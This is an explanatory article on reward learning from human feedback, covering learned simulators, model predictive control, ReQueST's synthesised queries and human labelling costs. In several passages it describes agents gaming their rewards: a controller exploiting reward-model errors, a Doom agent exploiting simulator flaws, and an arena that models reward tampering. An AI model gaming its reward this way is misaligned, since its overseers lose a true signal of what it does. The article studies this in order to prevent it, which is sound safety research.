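# Having people act in simulators to produce informative trajectories and cut the cost of human feedback

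## Reward models, learned simulators and what a human answer costs

Reward learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game, on people's judgements of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, needs a reward function, a formula that gives every situation a number. That formula is easy to write for the board game Go but hard to write for driving a car, although most people can tell good driving from bad when they see it. So a person answers questions about examples of behaviour, a neural network learns to predict the answers, and the agent learns to act in ways the network rates highly. One way to get useful examples is to have a person act them out in a simulator.

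Car Racing, a small video game seen from above, is a common test of whether a car can learn to stay on the road. Each episode has a new random track, and the controls are steering, accelerator and brake. A car that steers at random mostly wobbles and spins, so a person who judges an hour of its driving conveys very little about how to take a sharp bend. Trial and error on a real road is worse. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car learning this way has to hit a post to find out that posts should be avoided.

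### From judgements to a reward model

A trajectory is the alternating sequence of states (what the car's camera shows) and actions (what the driver does) over a whole drive. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. A query is one request for a person's judgement, which may be a label for a single moment ("good", "unsafe", "neutral") or a preference between two segments. The reward model is the network trained on the answers. It takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and returns a number, $\hat r(s,a)$.

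A label translates into a number easily enough, but a preference only ranks two clips. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them, closed the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the sum of predicted rewards over a segment $\sigma$. The predicted chance that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

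$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

If the reward model gives the first clip a total of 3 and the second a total of 2, the difference is 1. Since $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, the model predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' scores to predict how often one beats the other. Since only the gap matters, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the predictions when the clips are equally long.

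Training adjusts the network to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + (1-\mu)\log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\big],$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 if they called it a tie. In the example, the expected answer costs 0.31 and the surprising one 1.31. People also slip. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95% and stops a single careless click from dominating the loss.

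The same loss gives a rough idea of which queries are worth asking. Its slope with respect to the reward gap is $P - \mu$. If the model predicts an answer with 99% confidence, the correction has size 0.01 when the person gives that answer and 0.99 when they give the opposite one. A hundred clips of uneventful driving in which the person answers as predicted will therefore barely change the network. A prediction of 50% doesn't guarantee a useful query either, because two nearly identical clips also produce it, and for them a tie is the right answer.

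A deeper problem is that ordinary moments can fit several different ideas of what people want. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which a train conductor can divert a train from one track to another. One reward function counts deaths, and a rival forbids diverting harm onto anyone. When one track is empty, or the train is already on the track with fewer people, the two functions agree, so no number of labels on such cases can show which one matches what people want. They disagree only when more people stand on the current track but some stand on the other. For the car, "stay on the tarmac" and "keep the wheel still" rank drives identically on a straight road but differently on a bend. An informative trajectory is one, like a drive around a bend, where a person's judgement should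 substantially change the reward model or the behaviour that follows from it.

### A simulator with a screen and a keyboard

Driving badly on purpose is a sensible way to get informative trajectories, provided it happens in a simulator, where no one gets hurt and nothing real is damaged. Some simulators are hand-built, meaning people programmed their rules, as in a physics engine or a driving game. Where no such program exists, a network can learn the rules from recorded experience. This learned simulator, also called a world model or dynamics model, predicts what follows an action.

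*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) built a learned simulator for Car Racing from 10,000 recorded drives with random steering. An encoder compresses each video frame into a code of 32 numbers, and a decoder turns a code back into a picture. The two learn together, by making the reconstructed frame resemble the original. A predictor then learns from the encoded recordings. It takes the current code $z_t$, the action $a_t$ and a running memory of the drive $h_t$, and returns a probability distribution over the next code, $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, h_t)$, because many environments are partly random. Each of the two training runs took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

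The simulator runs by itself when the predictor takes each code it predicts as its next input. To let a person play, the decoder draws the current code on a screen, the person presses an arrow key, the predictor computes the next code from the current code and that key, and the decoder draws again. Ha and Schmidhuber's online demonstration let visitors override the agent's steering in this way, and Kazantzidis and colleagues have a person drive a similar simulator to collect trajectories to be judged. The decoder is mainly for the human. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats it as optional because a planning program can work on the codes directly.

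A person driving in a learned simulator needs a model that responds correctly to the keys. A model may generate a believable road that bends left whatever the person presses. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore consider plausible video of limited use for control unless it follows the action (*World Model for Robot Learning*).

Learned simulators have improved greatly on this point. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained one on 2,541 hours of the building game Minecraft and had a person use a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as digging a pit or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with 5 in the best earlier simulator they tested. The new simulator runs at 21 frames a second on one processor, but its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so it has no record of anything that left the screen earlier.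 *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) simulates city driving on a single consumer graphics card, using a crude, blocky version of the scene to fix where the buildings and vehicles are and a learned model to add the detail.

None of these simulators is exact, and an optimiser will find the places where they are wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a case from Ha and Schmidhuber's experiments with the shooting game Doom, in which the agent had to dodge fireballs inside a learned version of the game. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing during some rollouts. A person playing in the simulator has less reason to look for such errors and a fair chance of noticing one. But a human driver cannot make up for gaps in the recordings. If no recorded car ever touched the grass, the simulator has no basis for drawing what happens there.

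### Planning with the two models

With a simulator and a reward model in hand, the car can drive without any further training, by model predictive control (MPC). The version that Kazantzidis and colleagues use goes as follows. The encoder turns the current camera image into a code. The controller generates $S$ random but sensible action sequences, each covering the next $H$ steps, and the predictor plays every one of them forward. The reward model scores each imagined step, and the controller picks the sequence with the highest total:

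$$\mathbf a^* = \arg\max_{i = 1,\dots,S} \; \sum_{t=0}^{H} \hat r(z_{i,t}, h_{i,t}, a_{i,t}).$$

The car then executes only the first few actions of the winning candidate, takes a new image of the real road and repeats the procedure. Frequent replanning matters because prediction errors accumulate the further ahead the model predicts, and starting from a new image clears them. This requires a lot of computation while driving, since 100 candidates of 50 steps already take 5,000 predictions per plan. Wang and colleagues note that this limits how many candidates a controller can consider before the next action is due.

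MPC also makes poorly chosen judgements dangerous. The controller searches for the highest predicted reward, so if the reward model wrongly gives a high score to cutting across the grass, the controller is likely to find that route and take it. This is reward hacking, and having someone judge a drive across the grass beforehand protects against it.

### Who chooses what the person judges

The experimenter can draw segments at random from the existing drives. This needs no special tools, but the person spends most of their attention on common situations.

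In active learning, the learning algorithm picks which examples a person will judge. It scores each candidate with an acquisition function, which estimates how useful a judgement would be, and sends the highest-scoring candidates to the person.

The ideal score would be the value of information, which Reddy and colleagues define as the gain in the deployed agent's performance after the reward model learns from the new labels. Computing it means averaging over all possible trajectories, which is infeasible for a car that drives from images, so researchers use substitutes. A popular one is to train several reward models on the same answers and look for clips on which their predictions differ. This helps with the ambiguous 50% above. If all the models score two clips equally, the pair is probably a real tie, but if half of them score one clip much higher and half the other, an answer will show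 that some of them are wrong.

A person can also choose what gets judged, by driving the simulator into situations that seem worth judging. A person knows that a fast approach to a hairpin is interesting even before the reward model has been trained on any answers, when an algorithm's uncertainty estimates are least reliable. But the person can't directly see what the reward model has got wrong.

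Actual systems mix these methods. They need a source of trajectories and a way to choose which segments to show people. In the system of Kazantzidis and colleagues, a human driver produces the trajectories, and the system draws pairs of segments from them uniformly at random. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, the partly trained agent produces the trajectories, and the system selects pairs based on disagreement between reward models. Anyone who claims that "human choice" or "active learning" saved effort needs to specify whether they mean how the trajectories were produced or how the segments were selected.

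### What an answer costs

It also needs to specify which kind of effort. Papers on human feedback tend to report the number of queries, which is one of at least six measures of effort. The Car Racing experiments of Kazantzidis and colleagues are unusually helpful because they recorded most of these measures.

| Cost | What to count | Figures from Kazantzidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Producing trajectories | A person's time at the controls | 5 minutes of driving in the learned simulator |
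| Number of queries | Answers given | 3,675 labels, 2,205 labels or 500 preferences, depending on the method |
| Time per query | Seconds per answer | 1.66 for a label, 7.09 for a preference |
| Waiting | Minutes a person sits idle while a computer works | 242, when an algorithm generated the trajectories |
| Compute | Processor time | 42 hours on a cluster to train the simulator for a harder version of the game |
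| Harm | Unsafe events in the real environment | About 50,000 steps on grass for ordinary reinforcement learning |

Asking a person fewer questions does not always save much of their time. When a person had driven the trajectories, the best model trained on labels took 2,205 answers and the best model trained on plain preferences took 500. But each preference took longer to give, so at the average time per answer the totals were about 61 minutes and 59 minutes. Since preferences saved only about two minutes, the case for them in that experiment has to rest on how well the car drives afterwards. The time per preference also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.47 seconds, nearly as large as the mean.

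Clip length can also distort the query count. Christiano and colleagues found that with longer clips, the reward model learned more from each clip but less from each frame. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to judge an average pair. After a short initial period in which people worked out what they were looking at, judging time grew roughly in line with clip length. Lengthening the clips can therefore reduce the number of queries while saving the judges little or no time.

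The most serious omission from query counts is the time people spend waiting. With the method of Reddy and colleagues, a computer took the 242 minutes shown in the table to construct 75 trajectories, a little over three minutes each. Answering the 3,675 queries about them took about 102 minutes, so the person spent roughly 70% of the total time waiting. Someone with other work to do would lose less time, but the trajectories can't all be prepared overnight because the algorithm bases each new round on the answers to the last one.

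The cost of compute can be comparable to the cost of labour. For one of their Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 for compute and about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage, so halving the queries would have saved $18 of the $61 total. A learned simulator needs additional compute and gameplay data. *PlayGen2* (2026) reports using 288 processor-hours and about 500 hours of automatically collected play for a single map of a Doom-like game, at a resolution of 160 by 120 pixels. Several tasks can share one simulator, since a simulator trained on recordings without rewards can be used for any objective in the same environment.

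Harm should be reported separately from human time, because there is no agreed way to convert crashes into minutes. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports it separately. In a 3D collecting game, an agent trained on data from human contractors showed an order of magnitude less unsafe behaviour than one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

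A claim of zero harm during training may not cover the recordings used to build the simulator. Kazantzidis and colleagues correctly count no unsafe steps for the methods that train inside the simulator, but the count leaves out the 600 games they had played in the original environment to teach it, some with deliberately unsafe driving. Unsafe driving costs nothing in a video game. For a real vehicle, they suggest using past failures or staged ones, such as a car rolling gently into foam barriers. Someone would have to arrange and pay for the staged failures before the five minutes of simulated driving could begin.

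## ReQueST, which synthesises trajectories for a person to label

A learned simulator can also produce trajectories without a person acting in it. In ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation"), Reddy and colleagues use an algorithm to search the simulator for hypothetical behaviour that seems worth labelling. A person then labels what the search finds, which amounts to answering what the researchers call "what if?" questions.

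ReQueST is meant for agents that could do damage while learning. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of a mobile robot that drives into a ditch and an agent that writes an embarrassing email to someone's boss. The agent starts with no information about how its environment works or which states are unsafe. If people labelled only what the agent had already done, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues, the robot would learn that the ditch was unsafe only after driving into it.

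### From recordings to a deployed agent

ReQueST starts from recordings of behaviour with no rewards attached, such as random driving or safe demonstrations by an expert. Two models learn from them. One generates plausible starting states, and the other is the dynamics model. Together they give any trajectory $\tau$ a likelihood:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

A drive gets a high likelihood if the car starts on the track and turns left when the wheel does, and a very low one if the car jumps across the map. For Car Racing, ReQueST's official code builds on Ha and Schmidhuber's simulator.

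The reward model is an ensemble, meaning several networks trained on the same task. Each takes a single transition, made up of a state, an action and the state that follows, and returns the probabilities that the person would call it good, unsafe or neutral. Every label $c$ stands for a fixed reward $R_c$, so the predicted reward is a weighted average:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} p(c \mid s,a,s')\, R_c.$$

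Suppose good is worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −1. If the ensemble gives a transition a 70% chance of being good, 20% of being neutral and 10% of being unsafe, the predicted reward is 0.6. The Bradley-Terry formula isn't needed with labels like these.

The algorithm then synthesises a trajectory, the person labels each of its transitions, and the ensemble trains on the enlarged set of labels. The next search uses the updated ensemble. This cycle repeats continuously, as Kazantzidis and colleagues stress, until the person is satisfied with the reward model.

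The agent acts in the real environment only after these steps, using MPC. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, ReQueST's controller improves a single action sequence by gradient descent, rather than picking the best of many random ones. It calculates how a slight change to each action would affect the predicted total reward, shifts all the actions in the direction that increases it, and repeats. The agent needs no trial and error of its own because everything it uses to plan came from the recordings and the labels.

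### Why ReQueST uses substitutes for the value of information

For a candidate trajectory $\tau$ with possible labels $y$, the value of information is roughly

$$\mathrm{VOI}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\text{performance after retraining on } (\tau, y)\big] - \text{performance now}.$$

Nobody knows the labels in advance, so the calculation has to cover every set of labels the person might give. With three possible labels per transition, a trajectory of only ten transitions has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible sets. For each set, the system would have to retrain the ensemble, work out how an agent using the new reward model would behave, and average its performance over all the trajectories it might follow. Performance also depends on the person's true objective, which the system is still trying to learn, so it would have to average over guesses about that objective too. The search would have to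 repeat all this for each of the many candidates it compares.

Reddy and colleagues therefore replace the value of information with a simpler acquisition function $J(\tau)$ and look for the trajectory that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

The first term favours behaviour that looks informative. The second penalises behaviour that is unlikely under the simulator, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. For example, a plain trajectory might have $J = 2$ and $\log p = -10$, and a strange one $J = 5$ and $\log p = -40$. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the plain one scores 1.5 and the strange one 3, so the person sees the strange one. The scores tie at $\lambda = 0.1$, and above that the person sees the plain one; at $\lambda = 0.2$, for instance, the plain one scores 0 and the strange one −3.

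The search uses gradients too, which is practical because the simulator and the reward model are both neural networks. At $\lambda = 0$ nothing ties one state to the next, so the optimiser could produce a sequence that no car could drive. As $\lambda$ grows, the states have to follow more closely from the actions, until the optimiser can effectively choose only the actions.

### Four acquisition functions

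ReQueST uses four proxies for how useful a query is: high uncertainty, high predicted reward, low predicted reward and novelty. It uses four because no single proxy covers everything that makes a query useful.

Uncertainty here means disagreement within the ensemble. One common way to measure it for a transition is to compare each of the $m$ networks' predictions $p_i$ with their average $\bar p$:

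$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}.$$

A simple case has two networks and only two labels, good and unsafe. If one network gives a 90% chance of good and the other 10%, the average is 50% and the disagreement is 0.37. If both give 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is 0, so a case that every network rates at 50% gets no priority. In Car Racing, Leike and Reddy found that the clip that maximises uncertainty shows the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down. This is a sensible clip to ask about because the edge of the road is the boundary between good and unsafe driving.

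Queries that maximise predicted reward check for reward hacking. In the 2D navigation task, for example, a dot has to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. After a few labels, the reward model may have learned that the goal is good but also give high scores to neutral areas beyond it. An agent using this model could stop in one of those areas and never reach the goal. A reward-maximising query goes to the same place in the simulator, the user labels it neutral, and retraining lowers the mistaken score. These queries roughly preview the agent's behaviour in deployment, because it will later search for high predicted reward in much the same way. They can therefore also help the person decide whether to stop labelling.

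Trajectories that minimise predicted reward send the car onto the grass as quickly as possible. They supply examples of unsafe behaviour, which may otherwise be rare in the training data. They can also correct the opposite error to reward hacking, in which the reward model wrongly gives a harmless shortcut a very low score. A reward-seeking agent will avoid that shortcut, so the mistake could persist indefinitely unless someone labels the shortcut.

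Novelty favours trajectories unlike those the person has already labelled. It is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on the reward model, so it is attractive early on, when that model has had little training. Its results can be odd, though, and in the realistic Car Racing clips the most novel behaviour was a car standing still.

### The experiments

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on MNIST digit classification, 2D navigation and Car Racing, with a program supplying the labels in place of a person. The simplest task was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It involves no sequence of actions, so it tests only whether synthesised examples are good for training a classifier.

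The two baselines, adapted from earlier work, collected trajectories by acting in the training environment. One acted randomly, and the other acted to maximise the current reward model, much as an agent does when it learns from feedback on its own attempts. Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST reached at least twice the baselines' final performance.

The navigation experiment was designed to expose a weakness in the baselines. During training the dot starts at the lower left corner, near the goal, but in the test it starts at the upper right, near the trap. A method that learns from an agent's own attempts gets no labels around the trap, because the agent soon finds the goal and doesn't cross the map. The method's reward model also misjudges the extent of the goal. ReQueST synthesises states in and around the trap, and the simulated user labels them.

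| Test results in 2D navigation (approximate chart readings from Leike and Reddy) | ReQueST | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60 to 80% of runs | 0% |
| Crashed into the trap | 90% at first, falling to nearly 0% | 70 to 90% |

Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states in this task, while the baselines had a failure rate of 75%. The ReQueST agent almost never crashed, but it reached the goal in only 60 to 80% of runs. In nearly all the other runs it must have done neither, so ReQueST had learned where the danger was more thoroughly than how to reach the goal.

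In Car Racing, the agent earns reward for visiting new patches of road and must avoid the grass. ReQueST's reward peaked near 1,700, while the baselines stayed under 1,000. Car Racing is a more demanding test than navigation because the reward model works from images and the simulator is learned.

ReQueST's advantage depends on conditions changing between training and testing. In an appendix, Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison with matching conditions, and ReQueST had no advantage or did worse. If the car will only face the situations it meets in training, it needs only labels on ordinary driving, and a query about a remote corner of the map uses the person's time on a place the car won't visit. The case for ReQueST is therefore strongest where rare situations matter, or where the agent will start from somewhere new.

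*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) later used ReQueST as a baseline on a different problem. An agent watches one demonstration of someone arranging objects and has to achieve the same goal in a new layout. The demonstration is ambiguous. For example, if someone places a triangle between a circle and a square, the goal might be for the triangle to be between them or merely close to both. The paper's method, GEM, proposes a new interpretation and generates an arrangement that would score differently under the new and current interpretations. A person or a simulated user then says whether the arrangement is acceptable.

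GEM performed better than its baselines in new layouts and needed fewer queries. Its reward model has built-in assumptions that goals consist of relations between pairs of objects and that some relations stay the same when the pair is rotated or rescaled, so it can create extra training examples without asking anyone. The result suggests that ReQueST's general-purpose search is somewhat less efficient when the designers know how goals are structured, but it doesn't show how much of GEM's lead came from better queries.

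### How far to trust disagreement between reward models

Reddy and colleagues also left out some of the four acquisition functions to see what each contributed. Leike and Reddy say each function's usefulness depends on the task and on how much data the system has collected. No function was best overall. Each experiment was run only three times, with a different random seed each time. Three runs are enough to establish a gap as large as the one in the navigation table, but not to rank four acquisition functions whose results are closer together.

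The functions that use the reward model depend on the amount of data because the model's predictions improve with more labels. With only a handful of labels, the highest predicted reward may mostly reflect how the networks were initialised. Once the model has enough labels to be mostly right, searching for the highest predicted reward is likely to find its remaining errors.

Ensemble disagreement deserves the most scrutiny because it is widely used beyond ReQueST. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, already covers it as "query-by-committee". Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call it the most common acquisition function based on uncertainty. It is easy to implement and targets errors that more data can fix, but it misses errors that the networks share.

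Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found a clear failure of this kind when they trained reward models on people's comparisons of machine-written summaries. At each step the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and used the one on which the ensemble disagreed most, up to a total of 4,096. This did no better than choosing comparisons at random. In a separate test with known answers, the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

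Gleave and Irving suspect that the networks were too alike. All of them started as copies of one pre-trained language model, with only the final layer newly initialised, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. Reward models trained from scratch, which are common in games and robotics, should have less of this problem. Gleave and Irving also point out that their algorithm could only choose among existing summaries, and that synthesised pairs might have been more informative. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about relying on disagreement between the networks, and a weaker reason for caution about ReQueST.

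*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a reward model in which several small networks share one frozen language model, and each predicts a reward. The standard deviation of their predictions is used as the measure of uncertainty. When the language model is large, this saves a lot of computing because only the small networks need training, but all of them will miss anything the language model fails to represent.

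Uncertainty estimates tend to be least reliable in unfamiliar states, which is a further problem for a method that seeks those states out. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) tested this on materials data by having models choose examples from a family of compounds absent from their training set. For fluorine compounds, which were very unlike the training data, none of the uncertainty estimates outperformed random choice. For iron compounds, ensembles did better on average, but the error bars overlapped. Materials data are very different from driving games, and the models chose from a fixed pool. Still, the results are a reason to keep the novelty function, which doesn't use the ensemble.

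Retraining all the networks after new labels arrive takes time. Zhou and Biyik avoid it by keeping a probability distribution over reward models. A network may have a huge number of adjustable weights, so they first find a small set of directions in which the weights can usefully vary. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a method from robotics for updating an estimate as measurements come in, revises the distribution over those directions. The system can then draw any number of reward models from the distribution and see where they differ. On standard control tasks, the method needed no more queries than its rivals, sometimes fewer, and ran much faster. A similar method might shorten the waiting in a loop such as ReQueST's, although much of that time may go into the search for trajectories, which faster training wouldn't change.

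### Realistic queries and informative ones

The weight $\lambda$ determines whether the person sees plausible behaviour or whatever scores highest on the acquisition function. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show Car Racing clips at a realistic and an informative setting of $\lambda$ on the project page. Most of the informative clips resemble the realistic ones but are more extreme and look less natural. The clips that maximise novelty differ completely, because the car stands still at the realistic setting but heads for the white void beyond the edge of the map at the informative one.

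In Car Racing, queries with no realism constraint became incomprehensible. An unconstrained search can reach codes that correspond to no image in the recordings, and the decoder's output for those codes need not look like a road. Reddy and colleagues found that the best value of $\lambda$ differed between tasks, so anyone applying ReQueST to a new problem has to find a suitable value, which also takes labels.

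There is a good theoretical reason to allow unrealistic queries. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares an algorithm that picks examples from an existing pool with one that can invent its own. It begins with the task of finding a threshold on a line from 0 to 1, where everything above the threshold is positive. Getting the error down to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ labels with random examples, but only about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ with binary search. For an error of one in a thousand, this is roughly 1,000 labels against 10.

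A pool is enough for binary search on a line, but it may not be on a flat surface, where a straight boundary separates positive from negative points. Suppose the pool's $n$ points lie along a curve and the boundary cuts off only one of them. A negative label for one point gives almost no information about the others, so in the worst case the algorithm needs labels for nearly all $n$. If it can also query points off the curve, it can locate the boundary by a procedure like binary search, and the number of labels again grows only logarithmically. A collection of recorded drives is a pool of this sort. It contains only the bends that cars happened to take, at the speeds they took them, and the most useful drive to label may be one that nobody recorded.

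The theorem covers only yes-or-no labels without errors. Inventing queries also doesn't help with every problem. If the positive region is a small interval somewhere on a line, nothing indicates where it is, so the algorithm has to search piece by piece whether or not it can invent points. A small, isolated hazard on a large map is a similar case.

In practice, the main obstacle is that people can't always label synthesised examples. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a neural network learned to classify handwritten characters from images it generated itself. Many of the images were unrecognisable hybrids of several characters, so they had no correct label. The same problem has arisen in medical imaging. According to *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (2023), Zhu and Bento used a generative network to produce uncertain images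 for experts to annotate, but the quality was low and many images belonged to no distinguishable class.

Synthesised queries have done much better when no person had to interpret them. Settles describes a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own experiments on yeast, where the label was whether the yeast grew. Its materials cost a hundredth of what randomly generated experiments would have required. The medical survey reports that Chen and colleagues generated heart scans in regions where their model was uncertain and used a physics simulation to label them. This made annotation up to ten times more efficient than with random generation.

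All of ReQueST's labels came from a program that the official code calls a synthetic oracle, so its experiments are closer to those with the yeast robot than to Baum and Lang's with volunteers. A program can label a smeared image as quickly as a clear one, whereas a person may get bored, misread a clip or change their mind about what counts as unsafe. The experiments show that the chosen trajectories are informative when labelled correctly, but not how often a person can label them correctly. Rahtz and colleagues later studied that question with human contractors in a 3D world.

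### Learning about danger from safe recordings

Reddy and colleagues demonstrated ReQueST in worlds that are easy to simulate. For the navigation task they hard-coded the dynamics, so the simulator was exact everywhere, including inside the trap. The result is good evidence about the choice of queries, but not that a learned simulator would have reproduced the trap correctly. Car Racing used a learned simulator, but Leike and Reddy acknowledge that its dynamics are relatively simple, that good simulators can be hard to obtain for more complicated visual environments, and that they had yet to test the method with realistic physics and other agents.

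In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah praised the four acquisition functions but raised a more basic objection to the claim that the method learns about unsafe states without visiting them. The recordings in the experiments came from a random policy, which does visit unsafe states. If the simulator is instead trained only on demonstrations of safe driving, it gives high probability only to safe driving, so it will hardly ever generate a crash for the person to label, and the reward model won't learn that crashes are bad. Shah concluded that the resulting agent would either stick to imitating the demonstrations or eventually end up in an unsafe state.

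Lowering $\lambda$ lets the search move away from the demonstrations, but the simulator has no data there, so the clip may show a car passing through a wall, or nothing recognisable. The navigation task avoided this problem only because its dynamics were hard-coded. ReQueST can rearrange what is in the recordings into new and more useful trajectories, but the recordings must contain something relevant to the danger.

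An agent can sometimes learn to avoid unsafe states from near misses alone. If recorded cars came close to the grass without touching it, a person can label the approach as unsafe, and the agent will learn to keep its distance. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some tasks have no such near misses. A robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost as soon as its grip opens. They suggest that a simulator could learn from dropped plastic cups instead, in the hope that what it learns carries over to porcelain.

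## ReQueST with human contractors in a 3D world

Rahtz and colleagues repeated the ReQueST experiment with people instead of programs. Contractors on a crowdsourcing platform recorded the behaviour the simulator learned from, and contractors also judged the clips it produced. The researchers also used a harder world, a 3D arena seen in first person through 96×72-pixel images. They wanted to find out whether a learned simulator could produce clips clear enough for people to judge, and how many hours of human work the process would take.

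### The arenas

The agent's task is to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two are out in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode lasts at most 900 steps, about 15 seconds, and ends early if the agent eats the apple behind the gate. The agent's starting position, the two apples in the open and the colours of the walls and floor vary between episodes.

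In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off, which ends the episode. The dangerous-blocks version represents an agent that can tamper with its own reward. The arena contains two red blocks, and the distance between them encodes the reward. A distance of about one metre means a reward of 0, and the environment moves one block $r$ metres further away to send a reward of $r$. If the agent bumps into that block, the environment puts the block back on the next step, but bumping into the other block makes every reward for the rest of the episode wrong. Touching either block counts as unsafe.

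Each version came in three sizes. Larger arenas are easier because the apples stay the same distance from the starting point, while the edge or the blocks are further from where the agent needs to go.

### Recording and sketching

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each walking around the arenas and produced 15,000 recordings with about 10 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 46 hours of play, less than a third of the 160 hours they spent. They were told to stay away from the edge or the blocks and otherwise to explore, looking at everything from many angles and eating apples only some of the time. A key on a keyboard is either pressed or not, so the software randomly varied the strength of each movement to teach the simulator about gentle movements as well. The work was dull, and some contractors stood idle or walked in a straight line. The researchers looked for such recordings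 by counting how often the actions changed.

The contractors who judged the simulator's clips used reward sketching. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method to teach a robot arm to lift and stack objects. A person uses the mouse to draw a curve below a video, and the curve's height at each moment represents how well the task is going. The video moves backwards and forwards with the cursor, so the person can go over a difficult passage several times. A sketch gives a value for every frame, rather than the single answer a person gives when stating a preference between two whole clips.

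Rahtz and colleagues gave their contractors a fixed scale for drawing reward curves. A view with no apple scores 0, a distant apple 2.5, a close one 5, and only an apple directly in front of the agent scores 10. The curve drops to −10 as soon as the agent gets too close to the edge or a block, and contractors may not draw anything between 0 and −10. A picture too blurry to understand scores 0. The reward model learns to predict these scores from single frames, with the scores rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

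In the first round, contractors sketched 500 trajectories that the simulator had generated from random actions. In the second, they sketched 200 trajectories, half of which maximised the reward model's predictions and half of which minimised them. The search could change only the actions, and the simulator generated every frame from those, so the researchers had no realism weight $\lambda$ to tune. They left out the uncertainty and novelty functions.

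The reward-maximising clips help people find errors in the reward model, which Cabi and colleagues had to do by running a physical robot. Early versions of their robot often exploited what they call "delusions", where the reward model gave high scores to unwanted behaviour. People watched for these episodes, sketched rewards for them and retrained the reward model, typically two or three times per task.

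### The human bill, for one task and for ten

Recordings for the simulator took 160 person-hours. Sketching took 8 hours in the first round and 2 in the second, with one contractor doing all of it in each round. So 94% of the 170 total hours went into recordings that contain no feedback on whether apples are good or cliffs are bad.

The reported sketching times are slightly inconsistent. Rahtz and colleagues also say each sketch took about 90 seconds. At that rate, the 500 sketches in the first round would take 12.5 hours and the 200 in the second would take 5, for a total of 17.5 hours rather than 10. The stated hours work out to 58 seconds per sketch in the first round and 36 in the second. They report a total of about 25,000 reward values, which is only enough for 500 clips of 50 frames, but even 500 clips would take 12.5 hours at 90 seconds each. It's safer to treat the sketching time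 as somewhere between 10 and 17.5 hours.

Sketching was also slower than in the robot project, where Cabi and colleagues report that one annotator could produce hundreds of values a minute. Here, sketching 25,000 values took 10 hours, which is about 42 a minute, or 1.4 seconds each. That is close to the 1.66 seconds that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured for a simple label. The blurry clips probably slowed annotators down, as did the instructions to keep heights consistent across videos and to redraw a curve until it looked right. So in this experiment, the main advantage of a sketched value over a label was that it carried more information.

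If $n$ tasks in the same arena share one simulator, the human cost of each is

$$\frac{160}{n} + 10 \ \text{hours}.$$

| Person-hours per task | One task | Ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings for the simulator | 160 | 16 |
| Sketches | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 170 | 26 |
| Total if each sketch takes 90 seconds | 177.5 | 33.5 |

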